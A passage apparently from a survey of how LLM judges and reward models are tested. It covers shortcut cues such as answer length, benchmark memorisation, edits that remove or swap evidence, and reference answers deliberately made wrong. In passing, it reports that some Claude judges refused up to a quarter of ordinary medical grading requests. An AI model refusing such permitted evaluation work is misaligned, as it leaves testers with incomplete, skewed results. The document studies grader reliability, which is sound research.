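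When a program removes the conflicts, the order in which it considers the items determines which ones survive, so the developers had to choose an order. Keeping the clearest votes first left 106 items, 90.6 per cent of them unanimous, while keeping the most contested votes first left 130, with 75.4 per cent unanimous. The developers chose the larger set because a test made almost entirely of easy decisions cannot separate a good judge from a mediocre one. The larger set's labels are less reliable, however, since a narrow majority might go the other way with different voters.

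The 130 items are all that remained of about 900 comparisons, because most had too few votes or no clear majority.

### Balancing length and upsetting difficulty

People chose the longer answer in about 70 per cent of the usable MT-Bench comparisons, so a judge could do well just by preferring length. To prevent this, the developers cut only comparisons won by the longer answer, until they equalled the number won by the shorter one. In an early build, they chose which comparisons to cut by how decisive the votes were.

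The two groups then had equal numbers but different difficulty. Annotators were unanimous on 16 per cent of comparisons in one group and 54 per cent in the other. A judge that was good at close calls would have done better in one group and so looked biased about length. In the final version, the developers also match the groups on the pattern of votes, and each group has 49 unanimous comparisons out of 65.

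The relevance task, in which a judge picks the passage that better answers a search query, had a similar problem. To stop judges from picking whichever passage shared more words with the query, the developers chose wrong passages that shared as many as possible. The wrong passages then shared more query words than the right ones did, so picking the passage with fewer shared words worked far better than chance. The developers then matched the two passages on retrieval score, a search engine's estimate of how well each fits the query. After removing any shortcut, a tester should check whether the opposite shortcut now works.

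### What can a program score without judging quality?

*JudgeSense* recommends publishing the scores of a simple rule that doesn't understand the text before publishing the judges' scores. On its final version, picking the longer text is right 48.2 per cent of the time for relevance and 50.8 per cent for preference. Picking the passage with more of the query's words is right 54.0 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 47.8 to 60.0), so a weak cue may remain.

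In August 2026, Chen and colleagues turned the same idea into a measure for whole benchmarks:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

Both terms are corrected for chance. Human agreement is the highest level a good grader could be expected to reach. The surface-only predictors are three simple statistical models. One uses only the length of a text, one uses counts of things such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and one uses sequences of three to five characters. None is given the evidence. If validation power is near zero, high agreement with the labels does not show whether a grader judges quality well, because a program that ignores quality could match the labels equally well.

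For a choice between two equally likely options, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. The best predictor's 67.4 per cent accuracy on MT-Bench therefore corresponds to a kappa of 0.35. If people reproduced 85 per cent of the votes (an invented figure), their kappa would be 0.70 and validation power would be 0.35.

The audit covered four public sets of answer pairs, plus one set whose labels simply record how each text was generated.

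| Label set | Where the labels come from | Pairs | Best surface-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role assigned when the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role assigned when the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role assigned when the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| Comparison set | How each text was generated | 5,078 | 99.6% |

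Guessing would score 50 per cent. The results show how well a grader could score from surface features, but not how much higher it could score, because they do not include a human ceiling for each set.

The predictors also learned from part of each set's own labels, an advantage that an ordinary grader lacks. Chen and colleagues could train a predictor on one set and test it on another for only two of 20 combinations, because most of the sets use different kinds of label. In those two, kappa was only 0.11 to 0.16, so much of what the predictors learned was specific to one set. An LLM judge that has never seen those labels would not necessarily pick up the same cues.

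Chen and colleagues also argue that the audit must show answers as the grader sees them, because a cue may appear only when two answers are side by side. The principle is sound, but their figures illustrate it only weakly. For MT-Bench, they contrast a kappa of 0.30 for single answers with 67.4 per cent accuracy for pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of only 0.35. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the predictors did slightly worse with pairs than with single answers.

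A tester can run the same check on newly edited pairs, preferably for each type of edit separately. In Chen and colleagues' own test set, the edited sentence is longer than the original in 64 per cent of edits that widen a claim's scope and 39 per cent of those that raise its strength. The rule "the longer sentence overclaims" is right on about 51 per cent of all the pairs, which is close to chance, but it would help a grader with scope edits and mislead it on strength edits.

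### Why one length control failed and another worked

RewardBench gives each question a chosen and a rejected answer, and a reward model passes if it scores the chosen one higher. The benchmark's designers required chosen answers to be no longer than rejected ones, to keep reward models from succeeding by preferring longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in 40.3 per cent of the released pairs, so the limit cannot have applied everywhere. But the control had still reversed the shortcut, because a reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would be right on the other 59.7 per cent, which is above chance.

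The best surface-only predictor did only 2.7 percentage points better than this rule, so length may account for most of what it used.

RM-Bench writes each right and wrong answer in three styles. If every version of the right answer is compared with every version of the wrong one, there are nine comparisons. A grader that always prefers the more elaborate style is right in three, wrong in three, and has no style difference to use in the other three. Style therefore gives no clue to the right answer, even though it varies a great deal across the benchmark. Accuracy using surface features alone is still above chance, at 54.7 per cent, so some other cue remains.

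Chen and colleagues expected human votes to be harder to predict from surface features than labels assigned when a pair was built, but they found the opposite with MT-Bench. They suggest that their account of where such leaks come from may be incomplete, or that people may prefer longer answers, but they cannot tell which. The 70 per cent figure in *JudgeSense*, which comes from the same collection of votes, fits the second explanation, but it does not show whether people liked length itself or the extra content that longer answers tend to have.

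The right remedy therefore depends on what the tester wants to measure. A set balanced for length tests whether a grader can judge quality separately from length, but it is a poor measure of how well the grader predicts ordinary human votes, in which longer answers usually win.

### Wrong answers that may be right

Benchmarks for search engines usually list documents that people judged relevant to a query. To make a pair, a tester also needs a wrong document, and the easy source is any document missing from the list. But nobody has read every document for every query, so a missing one may be relevant. The risk is greatest when the tester picks a document on a similar topic to make the test harder. A grader that prefers this document may be marked wrong for a correct choice.

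A typical sign of a problem with these pairs is that several strong graders choose the same document labeled as wrong. People could read a sample of those cases to find out whether the graders or the labels are at fault.

*JudgeSense* avoids the problem by using TREC-COVID, a collection of medical search results in which people marked tens of thousands of documents as not relevant. Every right passage has the top grade of 2, and every wrong one has a grade of 0, meaning that a person read and rejected it. The paper leaves out documents with the middle grade. Few collections have so many explicit rejections, so this remedy limits the choice of sources.

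### Base items the grader has memorised

Published benchmarks often end up in the training data of the models that testers later examine. A grader that has memorized a question and its answer may appear more or less sensitive than it really is, depending on the edit. If the tester damages the answer, memorization helps the grader detect the change, so the test overstates how well the grader would do on material it has never seen. If the tester changes the source text but not the answer, the grader may keep its old score because it has memorized the answer.

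Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, tested memorisation in models that answer questions about images, but their method can also be applied to graders. They deliberately trained two models on the questions of MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, and then changed the pictures so that a different option became correct. In an example from another benchmark, an image generator redrew a speed-limit sign with a new number. A model that has memorised the old answer will tend to repeat it.

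| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, without the extra training | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, after three passes through the questions | 54.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, without the extra training | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after three passes through the questions | 96.0% | 63.6% |

Both models did much worse on the altered images once they had memorised the originals. Both are small and were already old by December 2026, and a larger model might memorise more from fewer passes.

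The equivalent check for graders is to change an item so that the correct verdict changes, then compare the grader's performance on the changed items with its performance on newly written ones that no model can have seen. A grader that does well only on the published items has probably memorized them.

### Edits that make an item easier

The same table also shows that the edits made the questions far easier, since LLaVA scored 31.5 percentage points higher on the altered images even without the extra training. Park and colleagues accepted this, and their method partly encouraged it, because GPT-4o tailored its description of each new image to the new answer, which brought out the details that pointed to that answer.

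Making the altered questions easier helps to detect memorisation, because difficulty then can't explain a fall in accuracy. But it also hides part of memorisation's effect. The LLaVA model that had memorised the questions fell by 16.2 points, while the same model without that training rose by 31.5, a difference of 47.7 points. A model with milder memorisation might still improve on the altered images, though by less than it would have otherwise, and so pass the test. To detect this, testers would need a copy of the model that hadn't been trained on the questions, which they never have for commercial models.

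Tests of graders have the same weakness if the errors in edited answers are more obvious than those in real answers. The tester can check for this by having people judge both and comparing how often they are right and how long they take.

### Edits that are incoherent, slight or unrealistic

Image generators often fail to draw legible text or precise shapes, which can leave an altered question without a clear answer. Testers who don't discard such questions will count a grader as wrong on items that have no right answer. After discarding them, Park and colleagues kept 478 of 1,500 items from MMStar and 440 of 765 from RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes. They report that the remaining items still represent the full sets.

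Other edits are coherent but change too little, like those of Chen and colleagues that annotators thought had left the claim unchanged. In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) damaged the output of translation, speech-recognition and recommendation systems and counted how often older metrics gave the original a better score. For one type of edit, they asked a language model to change a sentence, and in their example "John said he did not like the cake she baked" becomes "John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made". The new sentence is hardly worse as a translation, but the test would count a metric as wrong for scoring the two equally.

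The quality of the base item also matters. In English-to-German translation, the metrics detected damage to good translations much better than damage to bad ones. Deviyani and Diaz conclude that the metrics perform poorly on bad translations, but also note that it is hard to make a bad output demonstrably worse. If the edits made no real difference to quality, the scores should not have changed. Only human judgments of the edited versions could tell these explanations apart.

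An edit may also introduce an error that no real system would make. Deviyani and Diaz give the example of a missing word in the output of a highly effective translation system. A grader that catches this error may still miss the subtler ones that such a system does make. Comparing the edits with a sample of the system's actual errors would help testers avoid unrealistic edits.

### Relying on one kind of edit

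When all the pairs are made with one kind of edit, the choice of edit can determine a metric's accuracy. ROUGE-1, for example, counts the words that an output shares with a reference and ignores their order. If every edit swaps two words, ROUGE-1 gives both versions the same score, so its accuracy is zero. If every edit deletes a word, it may do well.

Deviyani and Diaz therefore made four damaged versions of each translation and transcript, using four randomly chosen kinds of edit. This reduces the influence of a single unsuitable edit but doesn't remove it. If one of the four is a word swap, ROUGE-1 can reach at most 75 per cent, however well it handles the other three. The average also depends on which kinds of edit the tester thought to include.

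Large differences in a grader's results between kinds of edit are the sign of a problem. Publishing a separate result for each kind lets readers see whether the grader is weak in general or only on one kind of edit.

### Keeping only the items a grader got right

Some testers drop every base item that the grader misjudged, then check how many of the rest it gets wrong after an edit. They reason that a grader can't lose an ability it never showed. But if the grader's verdicts are partly random, its accuracy on the remaining items will tend to fall even when the edit has no effect.

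Suppose a grader has a 90 per cent chance of judging any item correctly each time it grades it. It gets 90 of 100 items right, and the tester keeps only those 90. A harmless edit that doesn't affect the grader leaves the chance at 90 per cent, so it gets about 81 of the 90 right. Its accuracy seems to have fallen from 100 to 90 per cent. Grading the unedited items again would produce the same fall, so the repeat baseline shows that the edit isn't the cause. The tester can also avoid the problem by keeping all the items, or by selecting them with one run and taking the base scores from another.

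Park and colleagues avoid this in their main results by comparing accuracy over the whole set. They also suggest comparing a model's behaviour on single items, which is riskier. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will get the original right and the altered version wrong about 19 per cent of the time (¼ × ¾), without having memorised anything.

A related mistake is to select edits by whether a model can detect them. Chen and colleagues avoided this because they recorded their verifying model's verdicts but did not use them to select edits. Refusals can also affect which items are tested. On the medical passages in *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7 per cent of requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. If the tester drops the refusals, each grader is tested on a different set of items. The missing items are also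 not a random sample, because a new wording can affect whether a grader answers.

To check this, the developers recalculated the results using only the 187 of 250 items that all these judges had answered under both wordings, and the estimates changed by less than 0.01. They also calculated the best and worst cases for the missing verdicts, which gave a range of 0.486 to 0.746 for Sonnet's agreement across wordings, so its single published figure deserves little weight.

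### How MM-JudgeBias reworked its source benchmarks

Lee and colleagues, whose test of graders that read images supplied the deviation and conformity measures, started from 29 benchmarks. The images include photographs, documents, charts, app screens, medical scans and exam papers. Lee and colleagues wrote new questions for them, because they considered many existing questions too easy and found that a judge could often assess the answers without using all the input. They built the test as follows:

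1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three questions for each image, at a randomly chosen level of difficulty.
2. The same model ranked the three, favouring questions that need both the image and the text.
3. Twelve human reviewers, who could see the ranking, chose the best question. They rejected it if it conflicted with the image, could be answered without the image, strayed from the intended subject or had no answer.
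4. Lee and colleagues selected questions to cover 12 subject areas.
5. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct wrote the answers to be graded.

The test of whether an irrelevant picture changes the score used a separate set of questions without images. The resulting dataset has 1,804 items, about 200 for each of the nine kinds of edit. Just over half are in the hardest category.

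This process removes several of the faults. Judges can't have memorised the new questions, although they may recognise the public images. The human review should catch most questions that have no answer or don't need the picture. Each judge scores one answer at a time, so answer order can't affect the score, and the answer is the same in both versions, so judges can't use its length as a cue. Using nine kinds of edit also prevents one unsuitable kind from deciding the result. But each kind has its own set of items, so a difference in results between two kinds may partly reflect how hard their questions are.

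The human review covered the questions but did not confirm how each edit should affect the correct score. Lee and colleagues decided that once for each kind of edit. This is a serious gap for the supposedly harmless edits. One of them changes the image's colours and may also mirror it, flip it or turn it upside down. Mirroring swaps left and right, so a correct answer about where something is can become wrong. A judge would then be right to lower its score, but doing so would reduce its conformity.

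Another edit adds a GPT-5.1 description of the image to the question. In one published example, the picture shows a bag that attaches to luggage, and the answer calls it a laptop or tablet bag. The added description mentions the bag's "flat, rectangular shape", and the judge then accepts the answer. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to look at the picture. It may well be one, but the description also gave the judge new evidence for the answer. People would have to score both versions to establish whether the correct score stayed the same.

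The models that helped build the test were also among the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and ranked the questions and then tied for the highest overall score, and all three models that wrote answers also graded them. A separate check by Lee and colleagues found that judges tended to favour their own answers. But GPT-5.1 wrote the image descriptions and scored below average, so the overlap doesn't guarantee a good result. To measure its effect, a tester could have models that aren't judges write a second set of questions and answers, and see whether the judges' ranking changes.

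## What do graders do when evidence is taken away?

Suppose a grader has the medicine leaflet from the earlier example and scores the answer "Take one tablet twice a day, with food" 9 out of 10. The tester deletes the leaflet and asks for a new score. If the score is still 9, the grader apparently wasn't relying on the leaflet. Testers have run the same check by removing questions, images, source documents and marking rules.

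An unchanged score shows that the grader did not need the evidence to score this answer, but not that it ignores the evidence when it is present. A grader might read the leaflet carefully whenever it is there and still give a 9 without it, because many leaflets contain the same advice.

### A missing question and a wrong question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, February 2025) tested four reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Two were Skywork-o1-Open-PRM models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were built on Llama 3.1 8B. The problems ranged from school level (GSM8K) to competition level (OlympiadBench). With the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question changed scores less than any other edit. Replacing it with another problem's question changed them more, and putting random numbers into the original question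 changed them the most of the three, especially on GSM8K. Deleting all the working and leaving only the final answer also changed scores a great deal.

Xu and colleagues plot these changes without giving averages, but a second experiment provides effect sizes. Each reward model picked the best of several solutions to the same problem. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7B mathematics model, and the Llama models among eight from a much weaker 1B model. The table shows the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four problem sets. (Two of the printed averages for Skywork 7B don't match its scores on the four sets, so they are recalculated here.)

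| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, scoring whole solutions | Llama, scoring steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question and solution | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

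The Skywork models lost 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points when the question was deleted, which may just be noise. The Llama models lost 3.0 and 1.9 points, between a fifth and a third of their gain over using no reward model. The claim that the question hardly matters therefore fits the Skywork models much better than the Llama models.

When the question was replaced with one from another problem, both Llama models did slightly worse than no reward model at all. Replacing the question would not affect a grader that ignored it, so these models must have been using it. Deleting the question probably did so little harm because a worked solution usually contains the problem's numbers and a description of what is being calculated, from which the grader can reconstruct most of the question.

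Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether the text is consistent and do not verify the reasoning. The experiment with random numbers supports this only weakly, because a good grader should also lower the score in that case. If the question mentions five apples and the solution starts with eight, the solution is wrong for that question.

A later experiment on GSM8K suggests that the value of seeing the question depends on the grader. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (October 2026) had LLM judges criticise solutions, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then revised. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points if the judge had seen the question and fell by 3.7 if it had not. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy fell by 2.0 points with the question and 3.7 without it. The judges were general-purpose models, so this experiment doesn't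 replicate the one on reward models.

Lee and colleagues' April 2026 study of graders that read images found an even sharper contrast between a missing question and a wrong one. Its deviation measure, which is 1 if scores always fall to the minimum, averaged 0.32 across all graders when the question was blank and 0.98 when it was replaced with an unrelated one.

### Graders that overlook the picture

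Lee and colleagues tested 26 judges: 22 general-purpose models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude, Qwen and InternVL families, and four models trained specifically as graders. Four of the general-purpose models ran both with and without reasoning. The table gives the deviation for some of the judges, all of which reasoned before scoring except GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Judge | Image blacked out | Question blank | Both missing | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
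|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

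GPT-5.1 kept most of its original score both when the image was black and when it showed something unrelated. It evidently compared the answer with the question and made little use of the image. The black-image result alone could have another explanation, since the answer might describe the original picture well enough to judge the rest. But that can't explain the result with an unrelated image, which doesn't match the description. The other OpenAI models had the same pattern.

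Gemini 3 Pro lowered its score sharply when the image was missing but only slightly when the question was. It did detect unrelated questions, so it probably inferred the missing question from the image and the answer. When both the image and the question were missing, the judge had nothing to check the answer against. Gemini 3 Pro then gave nearly the lowest possible score, while GPT-5.1's scores fell by only a fifth of the possible amount.

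Reasoning before scoring usually helped. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.39 when the image was missing and from 0.54 to 0.89 when both inputs were missing. Qwen3-VL-8B was an exception. With both inputs missing, its ordinary version had a deviation of 0.91 and its reasoning version only 0.41. Instructions to inspect each input in turn had a modest effect, raising the overall reliability score of the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.66 to 0.73 and that of GPT-5 mini from 0.61 to 0.65, but hardly changing LLaVA-Critic-7B's.

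Some judges may have given high scores only because the instructions required a number. Lee and colleagues therefore let three judges answer "N/A" and excluded those cases from the results. Average deviation for missing inputs then fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.38 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.31 to 0.18 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. They take this as support for the original test, since the judges abstained on only 17, 26 and 7 per cent of all items, respectively.

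But "N/A" is a sensible response to missing evidence, so leaving out those responses discards many cases that a judge handled well. The percentages also cover all nine kinds of edit, but only three kinds, about a third of the items, remove something. If all of Qwen's abstentions were on those items, it abstained on more than three quarters of them. The original test may therefore have made some judges look less aware of missing evidence than they were.

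The harmless edits changed scores much less. Average conformity, which is 1 when scores don't move, was 0.84 after changes to the image's appearance, 0.86 after adding a description, 0.87 after writing words on the image and 0.91 after adding an irrelevant image to a text-only task. Much of this movement could be noise, because the average variance between repeated runs was 0.8. If that is the variance of a single item's score, two runs on identical input would typically differ by about one point, which alone would lower conformity to between 0.80 and 0.89. Noise can't explain the result for LLaVA-Critic-7B, however, because its scores did not vary between runs and its conformity was still only 0.82 after adding a description.

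### When one piece of evidence makes up for another

Graders often have several pieces of evidence that point to the same conclusion, so removing one may make little difference even if the grader uses them all. This makes the partial removals harder to interpret in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (October 2026), which tested whether judges rely on names when they match database records. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 500 pairs of matching records from each of three sources. The tester hid 30 or 50 per cent of the evidence, or replaced the names with anonymous labels.

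These are Claude Opus 4.7's average drops on a scale from 0 to 10, with instructions to use only the evidence provided:

| Source of the records | 30% of evidence hidden | 50% hidden | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia and Wikidata (general knowledge) | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| DBpedia and YAGO (general knowledge) | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| MeSH and SNOMED CT (medical terms) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3.88 |

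On the medical records, hiding the names lowered the average score by between 1.1 and 4.4 points for every judge and every set of instructions. Hiding half the evidence never lowered the average by more than 0.64 points. As a control, the tester shuffled the order of the evidence, which should have no effect. After shuffling, fewer than 5 per cent of scores fell by more than two points in 25 of 27 combinations of judge, instructions and source, so the large medical drops were not just a reaction to any change in the input.

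The study treats reliance on names as a shortcut, but a matching name may be the best evidence available for the two medical databases, which describe their entries using entirely different types of property. If so, a careful grader should become less confident when the names are removed. By contrast, the director and cast may be enough to identify a well-known film without its title, particularly if the grader recognises the film despite being told to treat it as unknown.

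Instructions to rely only on the evidence had opposite effects on different judges. When the names of medical terms were hidden, 18 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by more than two points under these instructions, compared with 66 per cent under a short prompt. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share was 69 per cent under the instructions and 48 per cent under the short prompt.

Hiding half the evidence had little effect, but that doesn't show that judges ignored that half, because they could still see the names. A tester could check whether they did by hiding the names and the properties separately and then together. Adding non-matching pairs would also help, because all these pairs were true matches, and a judge that gave every pair a 9 would have looked unaffected by any removal.

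Kumar and colleagues varied several inputs in every combination, on 166 answers written from retrieved passages. Averaged over the combinations, showing Gemini 2.5 Flash the source raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. Listing the requirements mainly reduced false complaints, and showing the question helped with neither. They calculated these effects after their planned analysis, which also varied the type of grader, did not give the predicted result.

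### Lower scores without better judgment

If a test removes evidence and counts lower scores as success, a grader can pass by becoming harsher on everything. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained an error. With the source article, it flagged 84 per cent of the faulty sentences and 31 per cent of the correct ones. Without the article, those figures rose to 93 and 80 per cent.

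Without the article, the judge almost lost the ability to tell correct sentences from faulty ones. It became far more critical of the correct sentences, so results from those alone would make it look very sensitive to the missing article. Instructions that asked for defects probably contributed, as did combining the complaints from three runs. GPT-5.1, which Lee and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, had erred in the opposite direction.

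Removing an input can even improve a grader. On short factual questions with no source text, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 54 per cent of correct answers when given the question and answer, but only 20 per cent when given the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and mark different ones wrong. The two prompts were also worded differently, so removing the question may not fully explain the improvement.

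### Does a stronger grader need less evidence?

In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, someone asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A chatbot replies that the passages it retrieved don't give a price, but one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. Without the passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash found nothing wrong with the reply in three attempts, and a more capable judge could not have found the price in the reply either. Gemini caught the error when it was shown the passages.

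To test whether capability helps more generally, Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 factual claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 0.5. All three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The documents added about 0.2, while the difference between judges was about 0.02, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

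The benchmark partly guarantees this result, because its labels record whether a particular document supports each claim. A judge without the document can only guess from the wording and its general knowledge. Three judges are also too few to show that capability never helps. On summaries of long documents, seeing the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. For translations out of English, the share of errors found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower with the source text than without it.

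Missing evidence does more damage when another model acts on the grader's criticism. In one experiment, 1,080 responses to detailed instructions initially met 84 per cent of the requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash then criticised the responses without seeing the instructions, and the share fell to 70 per cent after the original models revised their work. When the models were only told to revise, the share rose to 87 per cent. The uninformed criticism led them to meet 90 more requirements but break 331 that they had met before. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but on a smaller set, criticism from a judge that saw the user's request without the requirements on format and wording still lowered the share by 8 percentage points.

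Strong graders also agree less with each other when they lose their marking materials. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro marked 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. With the official grading regulation and a model answer, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77. It fell to 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. Three repeat runs with all the materials gave values between 0.76 and 0.82, so rerun noise is unlikely to explain the drops, although 15 essays are too few to measure them precisely.

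The regulation sets how many points each combination of conclusion and reasoning is worth. Without it, each judge had to invent a scale, and GPT-5.4 Pro's average score rose by 0.87 points out of 10. Without the model answer, each judge also had to work out the law, and one essay's score moved by 3.5 points.

Higher agreement doesn't show that the materials made the judges more accurate. On three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing a key section of the law, one human examiner gave 1 or 2 points and the other two gave between 6 and 8. The regulation doesn't determine which scoring is right. A shared model answer could bring three judges to the same score without resolving that question, or lead them all to the same mistake.

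### Telling the explanations apart

A removal test can have several explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Result | Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays | The answer repeats the evidence | Substitute evidence from another item |
| Score stays | The grader already knows the fact | Use invented facts that no model can have learned |
| Score stays | The remaining evidence is enough | Remove the pieces separately and together |
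| Score changes | The grader's scores are noisy | Grade the complete input twice |
| Score changes | The input looks short or broken | Replace the evidence with irrelevant text of equal length |
| Score falls | The grader has become harsher on everything | Include wrong answers as well as right ones |

A grader may mistake irrelevant text for the real source, so it is not a neutral replacement. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a source of similar length from another item, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The share of real errors it found also rose, from 61 to 76 per cent, because a grader that complains about more of the text will flag more real errors by accident. A tester who looked only at that share would have concluded that the wrong source was useful. With the true source, the grader found 92 per cent of the errors and made 7.5 false complaints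 per error-free answer.

Deleting different parts of the true source is a cleaner control. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the text, the judge found 90.8 per cent of the errors, compared with 92.7 per cent with the full source. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When they deleted those sentences and kept the rest, false complaints nearly tripled. The larger deletion did much less harm, so the damage came from losing relevant content, not from shortening the text. A small language model matched complaints to real errors in these experiments, so the exact percentages are less certain than those for the 1,100 labelled claims.

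One small experiment can combine several of these controls. Suppose the leaflet describes an invented medicine, so no grader can know the correct dose without reading it. Two graders score a right answer and a wrong one, first with the leaflet and then with irrelevant text of the same length.

| What the grader sees | Grader A, right answer | Grader A, wrong answer | Grader B, right answer | Grader B, wrong answer |
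|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaflet | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Irrelevant text | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Grader A's scores for the right and wrong answers are six points apart with the leaflet and identical without it. Grader B's are one point apart in both cases, so grader B did not use the leaflet to check the dose, although its score for the right answer falls by five points when the leaflet is removed. Grader A's score for that answer falls by only three points, which makes grader B look more sensitive if the right answer is considered alone.

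## Do graders follow evidence or rules that contradict what they believe?

A test with a leaflet for an invented medicine shows only whether a grader can use evidence, because the model cannot have learned the dose in training. Real evidence may contradict what the model learned. For example, the recommended dose of a medicine may have changed since training, or a company may forbid content that most people consider harmless. The developer usually wants the grader to apply the material it is given. A grader's belief here means the answer the model gives without such material.

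### Swapping the reference answer

In January 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave judges reference answers that were deliberately wrong. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces him with another person's name from the same dataset, here Joyce John II, who never played football. A plausible swap uses a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to sound believable, here the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. GPT-4o then wrote one answer to match each reference. Two references and two answers give four cases:

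| Reference | Answer names Buffon | Answer names Joyce John II |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Correct | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Incorrect | Correct |

The labels follow from the judge's instructions, which OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark. An answer is correct if it contains the important information in the reference and doesn't contradict it. The measure is

gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

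Each accuracy is an average over the two answers. A judge that ignored the reference and went by the true answer would score 100 per cent with the original reference and 0 with the swapped one, so the gap can reach 100 points. But a judge that marked everything incorrect would score 50 per cent both times and have no gap, so the gap is hard to interpret without the accuracies.

Thirteen judges graded answers from four datasets. The gaps were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. These are results for random swaps, in per cent:

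| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the answer matching the swapped reference | Accepted the original answer despite the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
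| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

(The last two figures for the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B imply an accuracy of 84.5, not the printed 85.2.)

GPT-4o's 49.8 per cent came from rejecting about 86 per cent of both kinds of answer, not from guessing. It apparently rejected the original answers because they contradicted the reference and the matching answers because they were false. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B accepted most answers of both kinds. Llama-3.3-70B accepted the original answer almost twice as often as the matching one, so it came closest to grading from its own knowledge.

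### Is belief the cause?

To check whether the swapping itself was confusing the judges, Lee, Hwang and colleagues asked each judge the questions without a reference. Where the judge's answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. The gap then nearly vanished on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, so judges can follow a swapped reference when they agree with it.

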